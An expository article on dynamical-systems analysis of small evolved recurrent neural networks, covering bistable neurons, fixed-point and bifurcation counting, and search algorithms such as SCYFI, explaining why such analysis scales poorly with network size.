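# Why phase-portrait and bifurcation analysis becomes intractable as evolved neural networks grow

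## What phase portraits and bifurcation diagrams explain in a small evolved network

Phase portraits and bifurcation diagrams come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. A phase portrait shows how a system evolves from different starting states, including where it settles and what separates the starting states that lead to different outcomes. A bifurcation diagram shows how this behavior changes as a parameter varies, such as the strength of an input or a connection. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial life and evolutionary robotics have used both to explain small recurrent neural networks, whose neurons feed back onto one another. Evolutionary algorithms produce these networks, which steer simulated animals or robots. The method works well for a handful of neurons but breaks down as the networks grow, for several largely unrelated reasons.

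### Controllers without a designer

An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population of random networks, lets each one control a robot for a while and scores the result. Altered copies of the better scorers fill the next generation. In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993) evolved populations of 100 networks for 100 generations, scoring simulated robots on how close they stayed to the middle of a round arena. They made no assumption about how a robot should do this, and they let mutation change the number of neurons and the wiring.

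After about 70 generations, the fittest robot alternated between straight runs and circles, which kept it away from the wall. The experimenters had added noise to every neuron, which made one neuron's output vary between roughly 0.55 and 0.79. One motor changed from half speed to full speed at 0.67, so the noise switched the robot between the two movements. Husbands and colleagues worked this out by removing neurons that played no part in the behaviour and reading time plots of the rest. They thought the design would be difficult to produce by hand.

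Randall Beer, who did much to establish this kind of analysis, evolved controllers for walking, following chemical gradients, telling objects apart and a task that needs short-term memory. In all such work, the weights exist before anybody knows what they do. *Walk the Robot* (2025), which evolves the gait of a soft robot, describes the solutions that evolution finds as often too complex for human understanding. The fitness score doesn't reveal the mechanism either. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) points out that an agent can keep a high fitness throughout its development while its neural activity changes. Finding the mechanism therefore requires analyzing the finished network.

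### The equation and its vocabulary

The usual network for this work is the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. Each neuron i obeys

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is a single number, the state of neuron i. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The leak term −yᵢ would, on its own, bring the state back to zero. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, and wᵢᵢ is the weight of a neuron's connection to itself. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any state into an output between 0 and 1, which modellers often interpret as a firing rate. The bias θⱼ shifts that curve left or right. Iᵢ is the external input, for example from a light sensor.

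While the input stays constant, only the sum of bias and input matters, because measuring yᵢ from Iᵢ instead of from zero moves the input inside the bias. A sensor reading therefore acts on the network exactly as a change of bias would. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, calls CTRNNs arguably the simplest continuous-time model with both the nonlinearity and the recurrent wiring of nervous systems. With enough neurons, they can also approximate any smooth dynamics.

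The state space of a network has one axis per neuron, so each point gives the state of every neuron at one moment. Over time, the network's state traces a trajectory through this space. A fixed point is a state at which every dyᵢ/dt equals zero. Behavior close to a fixed point can be found from the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the right-hand side of the network's equations. For a CTRNN with all time constants equal to one, the entry in row i and column j is wᵢⱼσ′(yⱼ + θⱼ), with one subtracted from each diagonal entry. The eigenvalues of this matrix determine how small displacements grow or shrink. According to Braun (2021), in *Lecture 05 State space analysis 2020*, nearby states return to the fixed point if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, making it stable, while at least one positive real part makes it unstable. Nonzero imaginary parts mean that the state spirals.

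An attractor is a set of states to which nearby states converge, and the simplest kind is a stable fixed point. The states that converge to an attractor form its basin, and the boundary between two basins is called a separatrix. A limit cycle is a closed loop in state space. If it is stable, the network can settle into a repeating rhythm.

A phase portrait describes the network at one setting of its weights, biases and inputs. A small change in the setting usually leaves the same attractors in slightly different places. At certain values, however, a fixed point appears, disappears or changes stability, which is called a bifurcation. In a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation, two fixed points meet and disappear as one real eigenvalue passes through zero. In a Hopf bifurcation, the real part of a pair of complex eigenvalues changes sign, and a limit cycle appears or disappears. Networks can also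 be trained to bifurcate. In *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours*, Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge (2026) trained simulated chemical networks to switch from one chosen behaviour to another as a parameter changes.

The codimension of a bifurcation is the number of parameters one must adjust together to reach it. On a chart with two parameters as its axes, a codimension-1 bifurcation, such as a fold, lies along a curve, and a codimension-2 bifurcation lies at a single point. Bifurcations of higher codimension are rarer, but Beer pays close attention to them because the more common ones radiate from them.

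### One neuron, worked in full

Take a single neuron with self-weight w, time constant one and the input absorbed into the bias:

dy/dt = −y + w σ(y + θ)

A fixed point satisfies y = wσ(y + θ). Substituting u = y + θ gives θ = u − wσ(u), the bias at which a chosen u is a fixed point. The Jacobian is a single number, wσ′(u) − 1. Because σ′ = σ(1 − σ) never exceeds 1/4, the Jacobian is negative everywhere if w is below 4, and the neuron has exactly one stable fixed point and no others at every bias.

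Above w = 4 self-excitation can outrun the leak. The Jacobian passes through zero where σ(1 − σ) = 1/w, that is, at σ = [1 ± √(1 − 4/w)]/2. Putting these two values back into the expression for θ gives the biases at which folds occur:

θ = ln[(w − 2 ± √(w(w − 4)))/2] − [w ± √(w(w − 4))]/2

The two ± signs are either both plus or both minus. At w = 4 the square root vanishes and the two folds meet at θ = −2 in a cusp, a bifurcation of codimension 2 because it requires specific values of both w and θ. For w = 6 the folds lie at θ ≈ −3.415 and θ ≈ −2.585. Between them the neuron is bistable, with two stable states separated by an unstable one. The portrait at three biases looks like this:

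| Bias θ | Fixed points y (w = 6) | Jacobian there | Output σ(y + θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.12 | −0.88 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.42; 3.00; 5.58 | −0.61; +0.50; −0.61 | 0.07; 0.50; 0.93 |
| −2 | 5.88 | −0.88 | 0.98 |

At θ = −3 the unstable state y = 3 is the separatrix. The neuron settles at 0.42 if it starts below this value and at 5.58 if it starts above it, so it can store one bit. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) describes the same property in biological neurons and calls it a never-fading memory, since only a sufficiently strong disturbance removes it.

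With the bias at −3, an input must exceed 0.415 in size, in either direction, to switch the neuron between its low and high states. If the neuron is in the low state, a sustained input of 0.3 brings the sum of bias and input to −2.7. That is still inside the bistable range, so the state shifts slightly and returns when the input stops. An input of 0.5 brings the sum to −2.5, past the fold where the low state disappears, so the neuron rises to the high state and stays there after the input ends. An input of −0.5 switches it back. The input must also last long enough for the neuron to pass y = 3, which takes about fifteen time constants at an input of 0.5 and fewer than four at an input of 1.

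As the bias θ rises slowly from −4, the output creeps up to about 0.21, then jumps to 0.96 at θ = −2.585. When the bias falls again, the output stays high until θ = −3.415, where it drops from 0.79 to 0.04. Within the bistable range, the output depends on which end the bias entered from, an effect called hysteresis. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) traces such a loop for a single neuron that updates in discrete time steps. That neuron can also oscillate and even become chaotic. A single continuous-time neuron can do neither, and a limit cycle takes at least two, because one neuron's state moves smoothly along a line. To return to an earlier value, the state would have to reverse direction, which it never does under a fixed rule.

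A list of weights shows none of this. Self-weights of 3.9 and 4.1 look almost the same, yet a neuron with 3.9 cannot store anything, while one with 4.1 can if its bias falls within a window about 0.01 wide. Weights of 6 and 8 look further apart, but both allow memory, and 8 does so more robustly because its window is 2.13 wide rather than 0.83. A neuron with w = 6 and a bias of 0 has no memory, because that bias lies outside the window. The bifurcation diagram distinguishes all these cases at once and lets us predict what will happen under untested inputs.

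Asking whether a neuron's feedback exceeds its losses, as with the single CTRNN neuron, also helps explain networks that do not follow the CTRNN equation. In nearly all their successful robots, Husbands and colleagues found neurons that excite themselves through three or more loops. They calculated that such a neuron sustains its full output if its total feedback gain exceeds 1.11, and three loops gave a gain of 1.5. Noise alone can then drive the neuron to its maximum output, which keeps a motor running without sensory input.

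### From attractors to behaviour

A mechanism similar to the one-neuron switch also appears in evolved agents. In *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*, Buckley, Fine and colleagues evolved agents to steer towards a light using a single sensor. The researchers moved the sensor from the front of the body to the back, or the reverse, without signalling the change. Because the agent cannot drive backwards, it needs two ways of steering. Networks without internal state failed in all 70 runs. Four-neuron CTRNNs succeeded in only three of 50 runs, and all three successful networks had two stable fixed points. When the researchers cut off the input mid-trial, the state settled to one fixed point if the sensor was at the front and to the other if it was at the back. Moving the sensor produced unusual input, which pushed the state across the separatrix. This explanation is as good as the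 method can give, because it links each way of steering to its own attractor and identifies the event that causes the switch.

Networks with more neurons can keep several bits in the same way. *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis* (2026) discusses a trained network that has to remember the last non-zero value on each of two input channels. It decides by jumping between fixed points, and each jump has a threshold, the smallest push that causes it. For the single neuron above, the threshold was 0.415 under a lasting input. The phase portrait also explains mistakes, because some attractors may have no role in the task, and performance suffers where the thresholds make it easy to slip into one of them.

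But attractors do not reliably correspond to behaviours, so counting a network's attractors can miss how it works. Buckley and colleagues repeated the evolution with a constraint favouring networks with a single attractor, and two of 50 runs solved the task. The successful networks also steered in two different ways, but both patterns lay within one basin, and the continuous interaction between light, body and sensor kept them distinct. Solutions of this kind also arose without the constraint in ten-neuron networks, where 28% of runs succeeded and half of the successful agents used only one basin during their lifetimes.

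A finished bifurcation diagram from a second case shows the same problem. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023), in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, evolved pairs of agents that move around a ring and have to find each other. Each agent also meets a fixed object and a "shadow" that copies its partner's movements. From 300 runs with two, three or four neurons, they kept 26 circuits that passed a much harder test and analysed one three-neuron circuit in depth. With the sensor off, this circuit has one stable fixed point, which corresponds to movement in one direction. At a sensor value of 0.12, a Hopf bifurcation produces a limit cycle. At a little over 0.5, the cycle ends and two stable states replace it.

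Merritt and colleagues asked whether the limit cycle, a rhythm that exists only at intermediate sensor values, served to detect a moving partner. When they plotted the state of the circuit during actual encounters, they found that the limit cycle had no crucial part in the decision. The agent turned back each time its sensor came on and turned again when it went off. With a partner who did the same, this continued indefinitely, but with a fixed object it eventually broke down. Across the 26 circuits, half of those that kept crossing their partner had a limit cycle, against 22% of those that crossed a few times and stopped, a difference well within chance (p = 0.34). The bifurcation diagram was correct for every constant sensor value, but the sensor value was hardly ever constant during the behaviour.

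### What "intractable" can mean

So even a three-neuron network can be intractable to analyze in one respect and straightforward in others. Researchers who call the analysis of a larger network intractable may mean any of several things, and they do not always say which.

Sometimes "intractable" means that the analysis takes too much computation. Testing ten starting values per neuron requires 1,000 starting states for three neurons and 10²⁰ for twenty. The number of bifurcations can also grow exponentially. The amount of computation depends on the method, and a better algorithm may make the analysis feasible if the answer itself is short.

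Faster computers cannot make up for an incomplete mathematical classification of phase portraits. Mathematicians know every phase portrait that can occur near a fold. But Beer wrote in 2021 that the full set of nearby portraits was not yet understood for two codimension-2 bifurcations, one requiring at least three neurons and the other at least four. A researcher can therefore locate one of these bifurcation points exactly and still be unable to list all the phase portraits that occur near it.

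A phase portrait on paper is also limited to two dimensions. Merritt and colleagues already had four variables to show, the three neurons and the sensor. They replaced two neurons' outputs with the difference between them, which sets the direction of movement, and used colour for the sensor. This worked because they knew how the motors used those outputs. With fifty interconnected neurons, someone might compute every fixed point and still have no view of the space that shows how those points are related.

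Finally, a result may be complete, correct and even possible to draw, yet still not explain the behaviour. The limit cycle in the three-neuron circuit and the single attractor of the light-seeking agent are both examples. Unlike the others, this failure can occur in networks of any size.

These difficulties need not arise together or grow at the same rate. A network of a thousand weakly connected neurons may have a single attractor that anyone can find in a second by running the network, yet knowing that attractor may explain nothing. Difficulty also does not always increase with size. Fasoli, Cattani and Panzeri observe in *The Complexity of Dynamics in Small Neural Circuits* (2016) that a circuit of a few dozen to a few thousand neurons can be harder to analyze mathematically than a very large network, and that suitable methods for such circuits were still missing.

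### One network or every network of its size

How far this analysis can scale also depends on what it is meant to explain. Beer wants a general theory of circuits, a map of everything that CTRNNs of a given size can do, so that neuroscience can move beyond isolated special cases. He has this map for one neuron, where the two fold curves and the cusp divide the plane of w and θ, which contains every possible one-neuron circuit. A network of n neurons has n² weights and n biases even with the time constants fixed, so the same map for ten neurons would need 110 axes.

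Explaining one evolved robot takes far less work than mapping all possible circuits, because its weights have definite values and its sensors usually vary only a few inputs. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows the fixed points of one 81-neuron network as it learns. It finds that new memories form at a pitchfork bifurcation, where one fixed point splits into three, and later at two fold bifurcations. The network is far too large for a general map, but it can still have a bifurcation diagram because learning traces a single path through the space of weights. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, likewise look for simple, low-dimensional dynamics inside large networks that training has already fixed. Both studies' findings would hold even if charting all ten-neuron circuits were proved impossible.

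A mutated copy is a neighbour of its parent in parameter space, so explaining why a population found one solution and missed another requires knowing the bifurcations around a network as well as its phase portrait. The 26 circuits of Merritt and colleagues are a modest step in that direction. They are enough to show that the limit cycle in the first circuit was incidental, but far too few to map the whole family of circuits.

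## How many fixed points a large network can have, and whether they can all be found

A network of ten unconnected copies of the neuron from the previous section, with w = 6 and θ = −3, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fixed points. Each neuron has fixed points at 0.42, 3.00 and 5.58, and the network is at a fixed point whenever every neuron is at one of its own. The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations without the unstable value 3.00 are attractors. Nearly all the others are saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. A network of fifty such neurons would have about 7 × 10²³ fixed points, of which about 10¹⁵ would be attractors.

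Searching on a grid soon becomes impractical. With ten starting values per neuron, a computer running a million simulations per second would finish a ten-neuron network in under three hours but need about three million years for twenty neurons. Random starts need far fewer runs. If each neuron starts at a random value between 0 and 6, all 1,024 basins of the ten-neuron network are equally likely, and it takes about 7,700 runs on average to reach every attractor. For twenty neurons the average is about 15 million. The work of listing every attractor grows exponentially with any method, because the number of attractors does.

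### Long lists with short explanations

This network can be understood without listing its 59,049 fixed points, because it consists of ten separate switches and the phase portrait of one neuron explains all of them. The same holds if the neurons are weakly connected. If the absolute weights arriving at each neuron from the others add up to less than 0.415, the other neurons cannot push it past either fold, so it remains a switch with a low, a middle and a high state whatever they do. A network of n such neurons has at least 3ⁿ fixed points.

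Stronger connections often reduce the number. Let some pairs of neurons inhibit each other with a weight of −1. A neuron in its high state has an output of at least 0.79, which lowers its partner's effective bias from −3 to −3.79 or less. That is below the fold at −3.415, so the partner has only its low state left. The number of stable fixed points in a ten-neuron network then depends on who inhibits whom:

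| Inhibitory connections | Stable fixed points | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | Any neurons may be high |
| A ring, each neuron and its two neighbours | 123 | No two neighbours may be high |
| Every neuron and every other | 11 | At most one neuron may be high |

In the fully connected case, solving the equations gives 21 fixed points: the 11 stable ones and 10 saddles, with one saddle on the way to each high state. All three networks have ten neurons, so the number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of the number of fixed points.

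This construction also shows that counting stable fixed points can be computationally hard. If each neuron exchanges inhibition with at most three others, in any pattern, the stable fixed points correspond one-to-one with the sets of neurons that contain no connected pair. Mathematicians call these independent sets, and counting them is #P-complete even with this limit on connections. No known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in the size of the network, and finding one would prove that P = NP. Running the network is enough to find a single attractor, but finding the one with the most neurons in their high state is NP-hard.

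Yet every stable state of such a network fits one simple rule, that no two connected neurons are high at once. So a network can have too many attractors to list, or even count, and still have a simple mechanism. The list matters when the weights follow no rule that a person could state. Evolved weights usually follow no such rule, since they all differ and mutation does not keep them regular.

### What is proved about random networks

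Networks with random weights are the extreme case of weights without a rule, and mathematicians can analyse them because randomness makes averages predictable. In the standard model, unit i obeys

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ S(xⱼ)

where S is an S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero. The weights Jᵢⱼ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance g²/n, so g sets the overall strength of the connections. In a very large network with g below 1, all activity dies away to the single fixed point at zero. Above 1 the activity becomes chaotic: it never settles or repeats, and tiny differences between two starting states grow.

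Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, used the Kac–Rice formula to calculate the average number of fixed points just above this onset. In one dimension, the number of zeros of a function f(x) equals the integral of δ(f(x))|f′(x)|. The delta function δ picks out the zeros, and the slope |f′(x)| corrects for steepness so that each zero counts once. In n dimensions, the network's velocity replaces f, the determinant of the Jacobian replaces the slope, and the integral is then averaged over the random weights. To simplify the difficult determinant, Wainrib and Touboul showed that, just above onset, every fixed point lies close to zero, where the Jacobian is nearly the weight matrix minus the identity. The eigenvalues of such a random matrix fill a disc evenly, which gives an average of about exp[n(g − 1)²] fixed points.

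The growth is exponential, but this rate was too high. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022) calculated the determinant at every location, for any g above the onset. Near the onset, their exponent is n(2/3)⁴(g − 1)³, with a cube in place of the square. For 1,000 units and g = 1.1, the leading term gives about 22,000 fixed points in the older formula and about one in the newer formula. Their numerical searches agreed with the newer formula. As g increases without limit, their growth rate approaches 0.264 per unit, so each extra unit multiplies the average number of fixed points by about 1.3. At that rate, 100 units have roughly 3 × 10¹¹ fixed points on average, far fewer than the 3¹⁰⁰ of the unconnected switches.

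Wainrib and Touboul also noticed that their growth rate matched the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate in a chaotic system, and conjectured a deep connection between the two. The corrected growth rate no longer matches the Lyapunov exponent near the onset of chaos. Stubenrauch and colleagues found that a network receiving strong constant inputs, different for each unit, can have exponentially many fixed points without being chaotic, so a large number of fixed points is not a reliable sign of complicated behaviour.

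The average number of fixed points can also be misleading, because a few networks with very many can raise it far above the typical number. If 99 networks have ten fixed points each and another has 10,000, the average is about 110, which is far from the number in any of them. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, therefore calculated the typical number, using the average of the logarithm. In their networks, inhibition dominates the connections, and each unit's output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. They found that the typical number also grows exponentially once the network is chaotic and that, over the range they examined, it grows only slightly more slowly than the average.

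In the chaotic networks of both studies, every fixed point of a very large network is unstable, so the exponentially long list of fixed points contains no resting state. The fixed points in the study by Yang and colleagues repel along only a few directions, fewer than 4% of all directions at one representative connection strength. In the model of Stubenrauch and colleagues, the fixed points lie on a thin shell around the origin, and the network's activity moves on a larger shell outside it. The velocity they predicted from the nearest fixed point still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the network's true velocity. A complete list of fixed points would therefore give a rough guide to the behaviour of a chaotic network but would not explain it.

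All these calculations assume that each weight is drawn independently, whereas selection shapes an evolved controller's weights together. The calculations prove that large networks can easily have exponentially many fixed points, but finding how many a particular evolved network has requires a search.

### Searching for places where the state hardly moves

Running a network forward finds its stable fixed points, and running it backward finds those that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, because almost every trajectory that approaches a saddle eventually veers away from it. Saddles matter because the boundaries between basins run through them. Sussillo and Barak solved this problem by replacing the network's own motion with a different one. If F(x) is the velocity of the network at state x, they define

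q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

This is half the squared speed. It equals zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and is positive everywhere else. The search then runs as follows:

1. Hold the input constant and choose a starting state, usually one that the network visited while performing its task.
2. Move downhill on q with a standard optimisation routine until q stops falling.
3. If q has reached zero to within numerical precision, record a fixed point. If it has stopped at a small positive value, record a slow point.
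4. Repeat from many starting states and remove duplicates.
5. Calculate the Jacobian at each recorded point to find the directions in which nearby states approach or leave.

Slow points occur because q can have a minimum where the speed is not zero. For the single neuron with w = 6, a bias of −3 and an input of 0.5, the low state no longer exists, but q still has a minimum at y ≈ 1.18, where the speed is only 0.085. The neuron switches slowly at that input because it slows down near this minimum. A list of true fixed points would omit this slow point, even though it determines the switching time. Sussillo and Barak therefore also keep slow points, provided that the linear term of the motion around each one is larger than both the speed at the point and the curvature terms.

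Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units trained to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three input channels. They started 600 searches from states along the network's trajectories and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

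The saddles turned out to mediate the switching between memories. When Sussillo and Barak raised the size of a pulse in small steps, the network's trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle and fell back, until a slightly larger pulse sent it over to the next memory. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the mechanism predicts how the network responds to pulses that the task never included. The result also shows that training can produce a 1,000-unit network whose relevant fixed points are few enough to fit in one drawing.

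The method can work even when the activity stays far from any fixed point. A network of 200 units, trained to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies, had one fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. Each fixed point had two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of their eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency. The analysis required a constant input because each fixed point existed only at its own input value.

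### How to tell that a search has missed something

This procedure does not guarantee that the list is complete. If 1% of searches lead to a particular fixed point, 600 searches have about a 0.2% chance of missing it, but if only 0.1% do, the chance is 55%. Starting from the network's own trajectories makes the search likely to find the points that matter for the task, but also likely to miss the others.

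A simple count can expose an incomplete list of fixed points. In a CTRNN with constant input, the leak term dominates far from the origin, so all distant states move inward. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem then implies that, if no fixed point has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, fixed points with an even number of unstable directions (including zero) outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The bistable neuron, with two stable states and one unstable state, and the fully inhibitory network above, with eleven stable states and ten saddles, both satisfy this rule.

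In the three-bit memory network, the eight attractors, sixteen saddles and two points with four unstable directions add up to 8 − 16 + 2 = −6. If the network's units have bounded outputs, as those of a CTRNN do, the total should be 1, so at least seven more fixed points exist that the 600 searches did not find. The account of how the network switches is unaffected, because the pulse experiment tested it directly. But the 26 points found are only the part of the phase portrait near the network's usual activity. Even a list that passes the test may be incomplete, because the contributions of missing points can cancel out.

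Researchers who want to count fixed points search much harder than those who want to explain how a network performs a task. Stubenrauch and colleagues kept starting new searches until they found almost no new fixed points, and counted about 40,000 in one random network of 100 units. Yang and colleagues used between one and ten million starting states per network and continued until they had found each fixed point thirty times on average. At one connection strength, they found about 1,000 per network of 200 neurons, far fewer than in the smaller network. The smaller network had different units and connections, which evidently matters more here than size.

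Even finding each fixed point thirty times on average does not prove that all have been found, because one that attracts a thirtieth of the usual number of searches still has about a one in three chance of being missed. Yang and colleagues could search this thoroughly only in networks of up to 200 neurons. They did, however, remove the uncertainty about whether a candidate is a true fixed point or merely a slow point. With their threshold-linear units, the pattern of active and inactive neurons turns the fixed-point condition into a set of linear equations. Solving these equations and checking the signs of the solution shows whether the candidate is a true fixed point.

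### Jumping between linear regions

The same property makes a different kind of search possible. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, studied networks that update in discrete steps:

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(zₜ₋₁, 0) + h

Here z holds the states of M units, the diagonal matrix A carries over part of each unit's previous state, W contains the connections between units, and h contains the biases. The function max(z, 0), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network is exactly linear within any region of state space where no state changes sign. M units have 2ᴹ possible sign patterns, so there are 2ᴹ such regions.

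Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for each negative one. The only possible fixed point in that region is then

z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹h

provided that the inverse exists. If the signs of z* agree with D, the fixed point is real. If they do not, the solution lies outside the region whose equation produced it, and Eisenmann and colleagues call it virtual. One could solve this equation for every region, which takes about a million solutions for 20 units and 10¹⁵ for 50.

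Their algorithm, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points), avoids most of that work. It picks a region at random and solves its equation. If the solution is virtual, the algorithm jumps to the region containing that solution and solves the equation there. It continues until it reaches a real fixed point or a limit on the number of jumps, then starts again from another random region.

Two units that inhibit each other illustrate this. Each unit keeps half of its previous state, has a bias of 1, and receives a connection of −1 from the other. If the algorithm starts in the region where both units are negative, the equation gives (2, 2), which is virtual because both values are positive. The algorithm then jumps to the region where both units are positive and finds a real fixed point at (2/3, 2/3), a saddle. The two remaining regions contain stable fixed points at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The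 algorithm never jumps to them from this start, so it finds them only by restarting in the region that contains each one.

SCYFI finds cycles in the same way, by solving for a sequence of k regions that the state visits in turn. A network of M units has about 2ᴹᵏ such sequences, too many to search exhaustively. In networks of two units, the number of candidates that SCYFI examined before finding a cycle grew only linearly with the cycle's length.

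To measure how the search scales with the number of units, Eisenmann and colleagues built networks around a fixed point chosen in advance and counted the regions SCYFI examined before finding it. In networks with weights of a typical size, the count grew with the square of the number of units. Of the 361 trained networks they checked, more than 95% fell within this typical range. The count barely grew when the weights were small and the fixed point was stable, but with unusually large weights the search had to examine more regions. These results concern the time needed to find one particular fixed point. Most of the constructed networks had several, and for large networks there was no complete list to show whether SCYFI had found them all.

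The proof that SCYFI needs at most linear time applies only to a narrow class of networks. It requires the norms of A and W, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector, to add up to less than 1. Under that condition every update brings any two states closer together, so the network has exactly one fixed point, which can be found by running the network, and no cycles. The proof also restricts the weights and biases so that all real and virtual solutions fall within a small number of regions. For networks with several attractors, which are the ones people want to analyse, the good scaling has been observed but not proven.

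SCYFI's guarantee of completeness depends on running enough random restarts that it almost certainly starts in every region. For 20 units, a 99% chance of having tried any given region takes about 4.8 million restarts, while an exhaustive search would go through about a million regions once each. The algorithm greatly reduces the computation needed to find fixed points and cycles, but not the computation needed to be sure that none are left.

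### What a complete search would take

Tools from operations research can provide certainty for networks of this kind. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of mixed-integer linear programming on ReLU networks, mostly ones without feedback. The technique handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable can represent whether a unit is active, and a few inequalities then reproduce the ReLU exactly, given limits on how large the states can be.

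The fixed-point equation of a recurrent ReLU network fits this form because it contains only one step of the network. A solver either returns a fixed point or proves that none exists. After each success, one adds an inequality that excludes the pattern just found and runs the solver again. The list is complete when the solver proves that no solution remains. Solvers can often discard large groups of patterns at once, but in the worst case they still need exponential time.

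The number of activation patterns also overstates the difficulty when many units act on a state space with few dimensions. Eisenmann and colleagues analysed a network with 20 ReLU units but only six state variables. They put the number of regions at 2²⁰, or about a million, but 20 flat boundaries can divide a six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 pieces, so most of the patterns cannot occur. The same reasoning applies to low-rank networks, whose lasting activity is confined to a few dimensions.

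CTRNNs have smooth units, so neither SCYFI nor this kind of programming applies to them directly. One can instead divide state space into boxes and calculate each neuron's highest and lowest possible velocity in each box. If any neuron's range excludes zero, the box contains no fixed point. This gives a rigorous answer for networks of a few neurons, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

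Whether finding every fixed point and cycle is worth the effort depends on the claim. Buckley and colleagues' finding that some agents used only one basin, for example, concerned only the states those agents visited. Claiming that a network has only one attractor, or that no input within some range could trap it in an unwanted state, requires ruling out undiscovered fixed points and cycles.

### Bifurcations that show up in the training loss

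Eisenmann and colleagues also used SCYFI to follow fixed points and cycles while a network was learning. Training by gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The loss usually falls gradually but sometimes jumps, and researchers had suspected since the early 1990s that bifurcations caused the jumps. But Eisenmann and colleagues mention an earlier study that looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and did not find one.

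Particular bifurcations of piecewise-linear networks have been proved to affect the gradient of the loss during training. In a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, a fixed point or cycle moves towards infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. If it was stable beforehand, the gradient becomes infinite for every starting state in its basin, and the next training step can change the weights drastically. In a border-collision bifurcation, a fixed point or a point of a cycle reaches the boundary between two linear regions and changes its character or disappears. The gradient then shrinks to zero, and whether the loss jumps depends on the behaviour on either side of the bifurcation.

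In a small demonstration, two parameters of a network were trained to reproduce a 16-step cycle. The cliffs in the loss lay along the bifurcation curves that SCYFI had calculated, and the loss jumped when training crossed one. A network with six state variables was then trained on voltage recordings from a rodent's cortical neuron. Once trained well, it had a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. At one point during training, however, the loss rose sharply, shortly after the network had been producing voltages much like the recorded ones. SCYFI identified a degenerate transcritical bifurcation at the jump, after which the network's state diverged towards minus infinity.

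Generalised teacher forcing can prevent the degenerate transcritical bifurcation during training. At each step, it replaces a fraction α of the network's state with a state estimated from the data, which multiplies the Jacobian used in training by 1 − α. If the norms of A and W add up to r > 1, any α above 1 − 1/r rules out the bifurcation by keeping the relevant eigenvalues below 1 in size. For r = 2, more than half of the state must be replaced. In one example, an α of only 0.1 was enough to smooth a loss curve that had several jumps.

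Evolutionary algorithms do not calculate gradients, so these theorems do not apply to evolved controllers. But a mutation can also move a network across a bifurcation, and a parent and child with almost identical weights may then behave and score very differently.

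## How bifurcations multiply with the number of neurons

A CTRNN of n neurons with fixed time constants has n² + n parameters: 2 for one neuron, 6 for two, 12 for three, 20 for four and 10,100 for a hundred. A complete bifurcation diagram would mark every point in this parameter space at which the phase portrait changes. Folds, for example, lie on surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space, so for four neurons these surfaces have 19 dimensions.

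### Which bifurcations appear at each size

A fixed point bifurcates when the real part of one or more of its eigenvalues reaches zero. A network has as many eigenvalues as neurons, so a bifurcation that involves three of them cannot occur in a network of two. The article *Codimension-two bifurcations* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists two bifurcations of codimension 1 and five of codimension 2 that fixed points undergo in systems without special symmetries:

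| Bifurcation | Codimension | Fewest neurons | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | Two fixed points meet and disappear |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | Two folds meet, and bistability begins |
| Hopf | 1 | 2 | A fixed point gains or loses stability, and a limit cycle appears or disappears |
| Bogdanov–Takens | 2 | 2 | A fold and a Hopf bifurcation meet; nearby, a limit cycle can grow until it hits a saddle and vanishes |
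| Generalised Hopf | 2 | 2 | The Hopf bifurcation changes from a gradual start of oscillation to a sudden one |
| Zero-Hopf | 2 | 3 | A fold and a Hopf bifurcation happen to the same fixed point at once, with one zero eigenvalue and one imaginary pair |
| Hopf–Hopf | 2 | 4 | Two oscillations with different frequencies start at once |

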